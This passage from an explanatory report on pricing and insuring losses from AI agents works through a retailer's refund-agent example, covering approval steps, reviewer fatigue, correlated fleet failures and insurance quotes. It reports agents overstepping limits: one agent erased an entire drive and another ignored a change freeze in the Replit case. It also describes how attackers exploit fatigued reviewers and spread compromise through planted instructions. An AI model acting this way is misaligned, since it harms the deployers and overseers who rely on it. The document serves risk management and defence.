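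Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the theorem with their simulated customer-service agent. They count an irreversible transfer as catastrophic if it is at least $50,000. Such transfers occur in about 0.59% of sessions under the worst attack conditions they consider. The bound on the expected shortfall is $29,708 per session, and the simulated figure is $147,979 because these transfers average far more than $50,000. Both exceed the $2,500 limit, so no amount of detection or rollback would be enough to meet it.

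They then search for the cheapest mix of safeguards that does meet their limits. A unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review and more than three times as much as a unit of rollback. The cheapest mix still prevents 99% of the catastrophic transfers, because no other safeguard affects them.

### Whether an approval step counts as prevention

The theorem assumes that review cannot stop the catastrophic action. But in the simulation earlier in the same chapter, a reviewer who sees a harmful action blocks it 90% of the time, even if it is a catastrophic transfer. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share q of catastrophic actions, the bound shrinks to 1 − q times its original size. The table applies that factor to the refund agent's bound and to their simulated shortfall.

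| Share that review stops | Refund agent without cap or alarm | Nagaraj and Lee's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,000,000 | $147,979 |
| 90% | $1,200,000 | $14,798 |
| 99% | $120,000 | $1,480 |

The retailer's reviewers would have to stop about 96% of runaway runs to bring the bound below $500,000. Nagaraj and Lee's reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of catastrophic transfers to meet the $2,500 limit. Review that stops 99% of these actions reduces the loss as much as a technical control that prevents 99% of them. An approval step therefore counts as prevention if the action cannot happen without it and reviewers reliably refuse harmful actions.

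An instruction to the agent does not meet the first condition. In the Replit case, for example, nothing enforced the freeze on changes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites another case, in which an agent trying to clear a project's temporary files erased an entire drive while running in a mode that did not require confirmation.

Reviewers often fail to meet the second condition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

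People also review less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates for agent-written code rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of one agent's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of another's, while scrutiny declined. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but it shows how rarely reviewers have a reason to refuse.

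Reviewing more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42% when software sent the reviewer the riskiest 64% of actions and approved the rest.

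An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, this attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of harmless actions for review, but never when it sent 26%. Turan assumed how quickly reviewers tire instead of measuring it, and used 125 deliberately difficult actions. The results support sending reviewers fewer routine requests, but the retailer cannot use them to determine how many its own staff can handle.

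In the experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), showing reviewers the evidence behind a request accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Adding a summary of the likely consequence seemed to reduce them further, though the size of that effect was uncertain. Reviewers who saw the summary approved slightly fewer harmless requests, and the deployer should count those refusals as a cost. An incorrect summary could also mislead a reviewer who trusts it.

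Software can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic says its automatic system matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though the company has a commercial interest in the result. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* says Anthropic had earlier reported that the system missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped its authority. If the retailer's software missed the same share of runaway runs, the $12 million bound would fall only to about $2 million.

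A deployer should therefore measure its approval step before entering a value for q. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a request. It adds that if approval is only a formality, the deployer should treat the agent as acting with more autonomy than its policy states. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the retailer's reviewers would have to catch about 70 planted errors without missing any to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 96% of errors.

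### What a stricter limit costs

A limit's shadow price is the cost of making it one unit stricter. The retailer can work this out by finding the cheapest set of safeguards for each limit it might choose. Suppose it can also have staff check a random sample of refunds every day, and each $30,000 a year spent on this halves the cost of a misread rule because staff find the mistake in half the time.

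| Limit on expected shortfall | Cheapest safeguards | Safeguards plus expected loss | Cost per dollar of stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000,000 | Alarm | $89,000 | – |
| $500,000 | Cap | $107,000 | 1.2 cents |
| $250,000 | Cap and alarm | $114,375 | 3 cents |
| $150,000 | Cap, alarm and $30,000 of sampling | $124,375 | 10 cents |
| $100,000 | Cap, alarm and $60,000 of sampling | $144,375 | 40 cents |

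The last column shows the extra cost divided by the reduction in the limit from the row above. Lowering the limit from $2 million to $500,000 costs $18,000 a year, or 1.2 cents per dollar of reduction. Lowering it from $150,000 to $100,000 costs slightly more in total for a far smaller reduction. Any limit above $1,644,000 has a shadow price of zero, because the retailer would buy the alarm anyway to save money.

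Nagaraj and Lee derive a formula for safeguards that remove a fixed share of the remaining loss with each unit bought. If the expected shortfall is H without the safeguard and the limit is B, the deployer needs ln(H ÷ B) ÷ λ units, where λ measures how strongly each unit reduces the loss. At a cost of κ per unit, the shadow price is

κ ÷ (λ × B).

Halving the limit therefore doubles the cost of removing the next dollar of loss. The retailer's sampling works roughly this way, since each additional $30,000 spent on it halves the remaining loss and so removes fewer dollars than the previous $30,000 did.

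A shadow price can also show that a limit is redundant. Nagaraj and Lee set one limit on the expected shortfall and another on how often irreversible transfers may occur. The frequency limit alone would require the deployer to prevent about 90% of the transfers, but the shortfall limit already requires 99%. Tightening the frequency limit slightly would therefore cost nothing. With a different threshold for a catastrophic transfer, the frequency limit could be the stricter one.

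Whoever sets the limit can use these prices to see what a stricter one would cost. In the retailer's case, reducing the limit from $500,000 to $250,000 costs $7,375 a year, less than 1% of what the agent saves. The calculation cannot determine how much tail loss the retailer should accept, and the prices are only as accurate as the loss table used to calculate them.

### Limits per session and per year

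A limit that looks strict for one session can permit a lot of harm over a year. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, review alone left 6.6 irreversible catastrophes in every 10,000 sessions. That was within their tolerance of one in 1,000, but at that rate a million sessions a year would produce 660 catastrophes, and the refund agent's 200,000 sessions would produce 132.

Dollar limits have the same problem. The worst 1% of the retailer's sessions amounts to 2,000 sessions a year. If the retailer limited the average loss in those sessions to $2,500, the agent could lose $5 million a year in them and still be within the limit.

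The retailer should therefore set its limit for a year and use it to calculate the permitted rate per session. If it would accept one irreversible catastrophe in 100 years, the agent may cause no more than one in every 20 million sessions. If the number of sessions per year doubles, that rate has to halve.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a per-session tolerance is not a meaningful safeguard against irreversible harm at realistic volumes, and that the deployer should make the harmful action impossible. A yearly limit accounts for volume, but testing could not show that the agent meets it. By the 3/n rule, the retailer would need 60 million tests without a failure to show a rate of at most one in 20 million, so it would still have to rely on a control that works however the agent behaves.

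## Losses that strike many agents at once

When an organisation runs many AI agents, their unrelated mistakes tend to average out, so the total loss from them varies little from year to year. But if the agents share a model, a faulty update, a weakness in the model, or an attack that works on every copy can make them all fail together.

Testing one agent does not reveal the risk of losses across many agents at once. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between attacks on different agents from 0.55 to 0.80, their simulated agent still met all its per-session limits. The extra losses appeared only in the total for the fleet.

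### How pooling works, and what a common cause does to it

Suppose the retailer belongs to a group of 100 similar retailers that share their losses, and each runs its own refund agent. For simplicity, assume the only possible loss comes from an agent misreading the refund rule, which has a 20% chance of happening at each company in a year and costs $200,000 if it happens.

If the failures are independent, about 20 companies misread a rule in an average year, and an average of about 31 do in the worst 1% of years. The expected shortfall is therefore about $62,000 per company, compared with $200,000 for one company on its own.

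In general, if K independent agents each have yearly losses with a standard deviation of σ, the average loss has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √K. If the losses of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the K agents reduce the variation only as much as

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 agents count as about nine independent ones, and no fleet of any size counts as more than ten.

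Now suppose all 100 agents run on the same model, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that an update makes them all misread the rule.

| Companies | Expected loss per company | Expected shortfall per company |
|---|---|---|
| One on its own | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 with independent failures | $40,000 | $62,000 |
| 100 with independent failures and the faulty update | $40,800 | $132,000 |
| 100 that always fail together | $40,000 | $200,000 |

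The faulty update adds only $800 to each company's expected loss but more than doubles the expected shortfall. Making the group larger would hardly help. Nagaraj and Lee prove that as a fleet grows, the expected shortfall of its average loss approaches

μ + M × p ÷ *a*,

where μ is the average loss per agent without the common failure, M is what that failure adds per agent, p is its probability, and *a* is the share of worst outcomes, which must be at least as large as p. For the group, this is $40,000 + $160,000 × 0.005 ÷ 0.01, or $120,000, even with thousands of companies.

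The result depends heavily on p, and a deployer may have little evidence of its value. Nagaraj and Lee note that a fleet's history may contain one such event or none. They recommend using expert estimates and checking how much the result changes with each.

### The fleet simulation

Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets of their customer-service agent. Whether a session came under attack depended on a factor shared by the whole fleet and on chance events specific to that session. They then calculated the capital each agent would need, at the 99% level, to cover its recoverable financial losses.

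| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 |

The expected loss was $59 per agent. With independent agents, pooling removed most of the capital needed above that amount. With a shared model, the capital required per agent was about five times as high as with independent agents. A deployer that treated 256 agents sharing a model as independent would set aside about $39,000 for the fleet instead of the required $200,000 or so.

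Nagaraj and Lee's figures show that pooling agents on a shared model cuts capital per agent by 65% compared with a single agent, although they conclude that pooling has essentially no benefit. More importantly, capital per agent levels off far above the expected loss, and adding more agents cannot close that gap. The exact level depends on illustrative parameters, and the calculation leaves out irreversible transfers.

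### How damage passes between connected agents

A failure that starts in one agent can also spread to others. An attacker who controls one agent may use a password it shares with other agents, or plant an instruction in a record they read. The attacker can also have that agent ask another to act, and the second agent may comply using its own legitimate permissions.

How far the damage spreads depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises. If the average is below one, the outbreak usually dies out, but if it is above one, the outbreak may reach much of the fleet. In a simulation of 4,000 agents with an average of two, a large outbreak reached about 80% of them. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated blocks limited an outbreak from a single starting point to 5% of the fleet.

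Separation gives no such protection against a faulty update, because the update reaches every block directly. Nor does it protect against an attacker who can break into all 16 blocks. To limit the losses from a common cause, the deployer has to reduce the number of agents exposed to it at once. If a tenth of the group's companies installed each update first, and someone noticed any fault before the others followed, the expected shortfall for a very large group would fall from $120,000 per company to $48,000.

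Separation also has to cover messages between agents. Suppose each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and another 0.4 through persuasive messages. Separating only the tools would stop the first kind of spread but not the second. Measuring only the spread through tools would be misleading, because 0.8 looks safe but the combined average is 1.2, enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee get the 1.2 figure by assuming that an agent persuaded to act can then spread the damage through both tools and messages.

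Agents on different models can still fail together if they copy one another more under pressure. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that this alone can create a loss that pooling does not remove, but nobody has tested whether agents do copy more under pressure. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human professionals. How much the models copied others also depended on their instructions, which the deployer can control.

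### Measuring accumulation before deployment

Insurers use the word accumulation for exposure that builds up behind a single possible cause. A deployer can start to measure it by listing the model, vendor, prompts, tools and credentials that each agent depends on. Nagaraj and Lee recommend a register of this kind, along with a concentration index. The index is the sum of the squared shares of agents that use each model:

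concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_m².

The index equals 1 if every agent uses the same model and 0.25 if the agents are evenly divided among four models. The deployer can calculate it separately for vendors and tools, since two models may run in the same cloud data centre. The deployer should also weight agents by the damage they can do. If the agents are split evenly between two models but those using one model control 90% of the money, the index is 0.5 by number of agents and 0.82 by money.

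The index does not give the probability or cost of a common failure. Nagaraj and Lee propose using it with other indicators to predict a fleet's tail losses, but they have not fitted the prediction to real incidents.

Scenarios help a deployer work out what could fail behind each shared dependency. CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers, groups AI losses into six families in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum:

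1. Legal exposure from a system's design or training data, such as a copyright claim.
2. Bad information that a person then acts on.
3. Bad decisions that the system carries out itself.
4. Physical damage or injury.
5. Attacks that use AI or exploit it.
6. Failure of a model, or of something else in the supply chain behind it.

The sixth family is the most relevant to shared models. It includes poisoned models, flaws in widely used connectors, outages, and model withdrawals. Laux and colleagues give a recent example of a withdrawal. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for only three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its shutdown, and did not return until 1 July. A company that relied on it would have lost the service even if its own agents had made no mistakes.

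To apply these scenarios, a deployer needs to know what each agent does with the model. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses a particular model but cannot easily show what the company uses it for, and that questionnaire answers soon go out of date. A deployer can get this information more easily than an insurer because it can ask its own staff. The deployer still has to supply the probabilities and costs, because the framework contains neither, and Laux and colleagues report no test of its predictions.

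Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a numerical score called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the sector, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed model. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that has an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10²⁵. The score is an amount of computing power, so a deployer cannot subtract it from the agent's savings or compare it with a dollar limit.

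Mehta designed the score for systems that AI developers use internally, with a public body combining the scores across developers. A retailer that buys access to a model may not know C, though it can leave C out when comparing two agents that run on the same model. The retailer would also need information about the rest of the sector to set A and R, because both are relative to other systems. An agent's score therefore falls when another company releases a more autonomous or more widely used system, even though the agent can do as much damage as before.

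Mehta warns that developers might choose favourable assumptions to lower their scores, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits. The paper contains no experiments, but Mehta plans to test the system with a pilot and simulated incidents. Mehta also acknowledges that the scores could give false assurance.

The count of dependencies is the easiest of the three measures to use before deployment. The group could list its 100 refund agents, note that they all use one model, and add a row to its loss table for a faulty update. It could base further rows on CyberCube's sixth family, such as one for a withdrawal just before Christmas.

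### What several models would save and cost

Using several models is the obvious way to reduce this dependence. Suppose a very large group divides its companies evenly among several models, and each model independently has a 0.5% chance of a faulty update in a given year.

| Number of models | Expected shortfall, worst 1% | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
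| 2 | $120,000 | $122,000 |
| 4 | $81,000 | $86,000 |

A second model does not reduce the shortfall for the worst 1% of years. A faulty update affects half as many companies but happens about twice as often, so the two effects cancel out. The second model does help in the worst 0.1% of years, because both models rarely fail in the same year. A group that fears a single ruinous event would value the second model more than a group with a limit on the worst 1%.

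Every extra model needs its own tests, since 3,000 clean sessions with one model provide little evidence about another. The second model may also be worse at the job. If its agents make ordinary errors twice as often, the 50 companies in the original group that use it will each lose an extra $24,000 a year, or $1.2 million in total. A different model also does not help when the fault is in something the companies still share, such as a badly written refund rule or the payment system.

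### Whether different models make different mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would have produced 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different providers.

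More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for correlated agents, the three models were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

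Adding weaker models can bring in more independent judgements, but it may lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On the main dataset, a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3% to their 68.0%.

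Some pairs of models seem to differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the scores of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. But an earlier comparison of forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, so a deployer should not assume that two models that differ on one kind of task will differ on another.

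Coming from different model families is also poor evidence that two models err independently. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the original model than one from the same family. The pairing whose errors overlapped least produced the largest improvement, though the experiment compared only six arrangements.

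Even accurate correlations between pairs of agents can understate the risk that many fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that on open-ended maths and coding problems, every model failed 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from pairs. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed.

These studies measured answers, judgements and forecasts, not harmful actions by agents. They are most relevant to a shared weakness, such as a tendency to misread the same ambiguous refund rule. They provide little evidence about whether two vendors will release faulty updates in the same year. Their relevance to attacks may fall between these two cases. Nagaraj and Lee expect that a technical exploit written for one system will often fail on another, but they see no reason to expect the same of a persuasive message.

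The group can measure the overlap on its own work before paying for a second model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to find shared mistakes. Suppose the group gives two models the same 1,000 difficult refund requests and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only two or three requests. If both fail on 25, a second model assigned to check the first would miss half of its errors.

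## Getting an outside price from insurers

An insurer that covers an AI agent will lose money if it underestimates the agent's risk. The insurer's quote therefore gives the deployer a second estimate from someone with a reason to get it right. The retailer can ask for quotes before the refund agent goes live and compare them with its own loss table, even if it never buys a policy.

### How an insurer builds a premium

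A premium has three parts. The first is the expected payout, which is the average claim given the retention and the limit (the most the policy will pay). The second is expenses, including brokers' commissions, staff and claims handling. The third is a charge for uncertainty, which covers the capital the insurer holds against bad years and the chance that its estimate is too low.

Suppose the retailer runs the refund agent without the cap or the alarm and buys $5 million of cover above a $250,000 retention. Both amounts apply to the total losses the agent causes in a year.

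| What happens in the year | Total loss | Retailer pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors only | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| A misread rule as well | $224,000 | $224,000 | $0 |
| A runaway run as well as ordinary errors | $24,024,000 | $19,024,000 | $5,000,000 |

Only a runaway run produces a claim, so the expected payout is 0.005 × $5,000,000, or $25,000. If insurers aim to pay out half of their premiums in claims, the policy costs $50,000. A $24 million runaway loss would leave $19 million uninsured, with $250,000 below the point where cover starts and $18.75 million above the point where it ends.

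The premium formula that Xu and colleagues use separates the charge for uncertainty from the rest:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR95(L).

Here E[L] is the expected claim. The insurer adds a percentage θ of E[L] and a percentage λ of the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. In the worst 5% of the retailer's years, the insurer pays $5 million a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average claim is $500,000. With θ at 20% and λ at 4%, the premium is $30,000 + $20,000, or $50,000 as before. With λ at 30%, it would be $180,000.

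An insurer that leaves out this charge is likely to run short of money. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, adding it raised how often premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 1.7% to 23.8% with λ at 30%, and from 4.5% to 79.8% with λ at 100%. Fewer customers bought cover at the higher prices. The simulated insurer had no outside capital and no reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Real insurers can charge less because they have both.

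Insurers of AI agents also have little data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer cannot price a refund agent by averaging such different events, so it has to rely on judgement, and judgements vary. The five earlier estimates of the chance of a runaway run, from 0.1% to 1.7%, would put the expected payout between $5,000 and $85,000.

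### What the retailer can learn from a quote

The retailer can use a quote to estimate how likely the insurer thinks a runaway run is. If an insurer asks $170,000 for the $5 million policy and aims to pay out half of its premiums, it expects to pay $85,000 a year, which implies a 1.7% chance of a runaway run. The retailer assumed 0.5%, so it should ask the insurer why its price is higher than that implies. The insurer may have found a route to a runaway run that the retailer's staff missed, or it may only be charging more for uncertainty. The retailer can't tell which from one price, but it might be able to from several insurers' quotes and the assumptions behind them.

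A low quote is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. CSIS cites a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking only shallow questions about security. An insurer trying to win customers in a new market may do the same with AI agents.

Quotes for different retentions, limits and safeguards are more useful than a single price. The table assumes that every insurer pays out half of its premiums in claims. The expected shortfall is the loss the retailer would still bear, not counting the premium.

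| Policy | Expected payout | Premium | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $12,144,000 |
| $5 million above $250,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $9,644,000 |
| $5 million above $100,000 | $49,676 | $99,352 | $9,582,000 |
| $24 million above $250,000 | $119,070 | $238,140 | $237,000 |
| $5 million above $250,000, with the $500 cap in place | $2,070 | $4,140 | $237,000 |

Lowering the retention from $250,000 to $100,000 nearly doubles the premium, because the policy then pays whenever the agent misreads a rule, which happens in one year out of five. The retailer would pay an extra $49,352 for cover worth $24,676 on average, and its tail loss would hardly change, so it should keep losses of this size itself. A high retention also gives the retailer a continuing reason to prevent these losses. Insurers want this because of moral hazard, the problem that customers may take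 less care once someone else pays.

The limit matters more for the tail. A $5 million limit reduces the retailer's expected shortfall by only a fifth. A $24 million limit would reduce it to $237,000 but cost $238,140 a year, almost five times as much as the cap and alarm together. An insurer that offers a lower limit than the deployer asks for may doubt the agent, or it may already insure many other agents on the same model, which could all cause losses at once.

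With the cap in place, the $5 million policy reduces the expected shortfall as much as the $24 million policy does without the cap, and the cap and premium together cost $44,140. After allowing for expected losses, adding the policy to the cap costs less than adding the alarm if the premium is below about $9,400. The premium may be higher than that, because an insurer has fixed expenses on even the smallest policy.

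A policy pays only after the insurer accepts the claim. If a loss of $3 million would leave the retailer unable to pay its suppliers, a $5 million payout several months later might come too late to save the business.

If an insurer refuses to quote, the deployer should find out why. The insurer may have found a fault in the agent, or it may exclude all AI without assessing individual systems. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that an underwriter should ask what authority the agent has, which actions need approval, and which outside systems it can change. An application that shows the deployer it cannot answer these questions is useful even if no insurer offers cover.

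### AIUC-1 and the insurance tied to it

The cap reduces the premium only if the insurer believes it works. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist, which CSIS calls the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), tries to solve this problem by combining a standard, tests, a certificate and an insurance policy. The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for the security, safety and reliability of agents.

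In AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the company applies the standard to an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The example matches the refund agent closely:

| AIUC-1 control | Evidence | What the retailer could show |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that authorise and check the use of tools | A list of the payment tools the agent can call |
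| D003.2 | Limits on rates or transactions | The $500 cap and a limit of three transfers a minute |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log of every payment |
| D003.4, optional | Human approval of sensitive actions | Staff approval of large refunds |
| D004.1 | An outside test of tool calls | A report on attempts to make the agent pay false claims |

The outside tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions beyond its intended scope. The test is mandatory at least every three months, according to the copy of the requirement in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*.

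Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, describes four steps, which usually take four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the agent's safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to fill them.
3. AIUC tests the agent with adversarial scenarios, such as prompt injections and unsafe tool calls.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

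Other organisations now take part. BSI offers the audit of policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added the certificate to its public registry in June. Companies that pass can buy up to $50 million of insurance from AIUC. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is one policyholder.

The certificate doesn't put a price on the risk. The test in AIUC's example is whether the agent stays within its assigned limits, and an agent with a $20,000 transfer limit could pass as easily as one with a $500 limit. AIUC says that the institution, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment has adequate controls. If the retailer bought its agent from a certified vendor, it would therefore need to know whether the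 audit covered a version with the same payment tool and permissions.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses what to certify. He advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

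A more serious criticism, which Zeltser cites from Zack Korman, is that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. The company being certified also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

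AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. A rating agency did not have to repay investors when a bond it had rated highly failed. The strength of the reply depends on how much of each claim AIUC bears itself rather than passes to other insurers, and on how soon claims arrive. An agent with a 0.5% yearly chance of a large claim has about a 90% chance of going 20 years without one, so a lenient certificate might cost AIUC nothing for a long time. If AIUC insured 100 such agents, it could expect a large claim every two years and would pay for its leniency much sooner.

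The retailer can protect itself by asking for the test results as well as the certificate. If the tester made 300 independent attempts to obtain a false refund and all failed, the retailer can calculate an upper bound on the chance that such an attempt succeeds, whoever paid for the test.

### Policies that pay when performance falls

Armilla, another specialist, arranges cover on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, with limits of up to $25 million. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* describes a policy under which the insurer first assesses the system, then pays if performance drops below that initial level. A single mistake is not enough for a payout, but the policy could pay if the share of a chatbot's information that was correct fell from 95% to 85%. Chaucer, one of the insurers behind the policy, says it would refuse some systems.

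Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold a similar product called aiSure since 2018. The insurer agrees with the customer on a target accuracy or error rate and pays if the system misses the target. CSIS mentions one policy for a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re had evaluated itself.

A policy of this kind could help the retailer with a misread rule but not with a runaway run. The refund agent handles about 548 sessions a day. If it overpays 50 customers a day, about 9% of its refunds are wrong, and a policy that required 95% accuracy would pay out. If the policy measured accuracy over a full year, however, 40 days of these mistakes would total 2,000, or only 1% of sessions, and it would not pay out. A runaway run could lose $24 million in one session out of 200,000, which would barely change the agent's accuracy over any period.

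Besides its performance guarantee for vendors, Armilla sells liability insurance to companies that deploy AI, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Liability insurance generally pays for harm to others, but in a runaway run the retailer loses its own money. CSIS notes that covering losses of financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't have. The retailer should therefore check which policy, if any, would pay for each event in its loss table.

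### Pricing from records of tool use

An insurer that charges every user of a model the same premium will overcharge the careful ones. Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task separately, using the customer's circumstances and the trace, which is the record of what the agent did with its tools. They call this trace-economic underwriting. The calculation has five steps:

1. Sort each recorded action into a class, such as reading, writing, payment or deletion.
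2. Score the action: r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε). Here α is irreversibility, β is blast radius, γ is uncertainty, δ is how late in the task the action comes, and ε is how clearly the agent caused the result. The w terms are weights, and σ converts the blast radius to a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Combine the average score of all the actions with the average of the worst ones.
4. Convert the combined score to a probability of a claim, p, and use the customer's assets to estimate the size of the loss, S.
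5. Calculate the expected claim: p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]. D is the retention, C is the limit, ρ is the share of the remaining loss that the customer keeps, and v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss.

The last formula again gives $25,000 when applied to the refund agent's whole year, assuming a 0.5% chance of a $24 million loss, no doubt about the cause and no further sharing. Step 2 multiplies everything else by irreversibility, so an agent that only reads scores zero. The method would have to detect a leak of customer records from the message in which the agent passes them on.

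Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and on 1,000 real records of coding agents from the SWE-smith collection. They assigned the tasks to four types of customer with different assets at stake. On the simulated tasks, a flat price missed the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price missed it by $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000.

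In the simulation, the overcharged customers then left. Those who stayed were riskier on average, so the flat price had to rise, which drove out more customers. Insurers call this adverse selection. If the retailer has installed a cap and an alarm, it should be wary of a policy that charges it the same as retailers without them.

The researchers also set the price using three types of customer and tested it on the fourth, with the real records:

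| Customer type left out | Records | Average error of flat price | Average error of trace-based price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 709 | $4,067 | $271 |
| Read-only | 162 | $2,558 | $10 |
| Support | 88 | $2,322 | $154 |
| Financial | 41 | $6,080 | $1,890 |

The method did worst on financial customers, the group most like the refund agent. The researchers used their own rules to generate the losses in all these tests, so a small error shows that the price is consistent with those rules, not that it would match real claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this supports the labelling rules, not the size of the losses.

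The scores were only moderately good at identifying dangerous runs. On 5,000 coding records, they reached 0.637 on a measure of how well they ranked bad runs above good ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A neural network trained on the raw records reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can check how it produced a price.

The controls that cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to $3,100, sent 18.8% of tasks for review. A panel of AI models achieved the same reduction but sent 51.3%. Needing fewer reviews could affect whether a policy is worth buying. When the insurer charged heavily for tail risk, insurance was worthwhile for 51.5% of simulated tasks without controls and 67.5% with the best controls.

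Before launch, the retailer could offer an insurer only records from tests or a trial release. These might be enough to price ordinary errors, but they would almost certainly contain no runaway run, so the insurer would have to estimate the probability of one in some other way.

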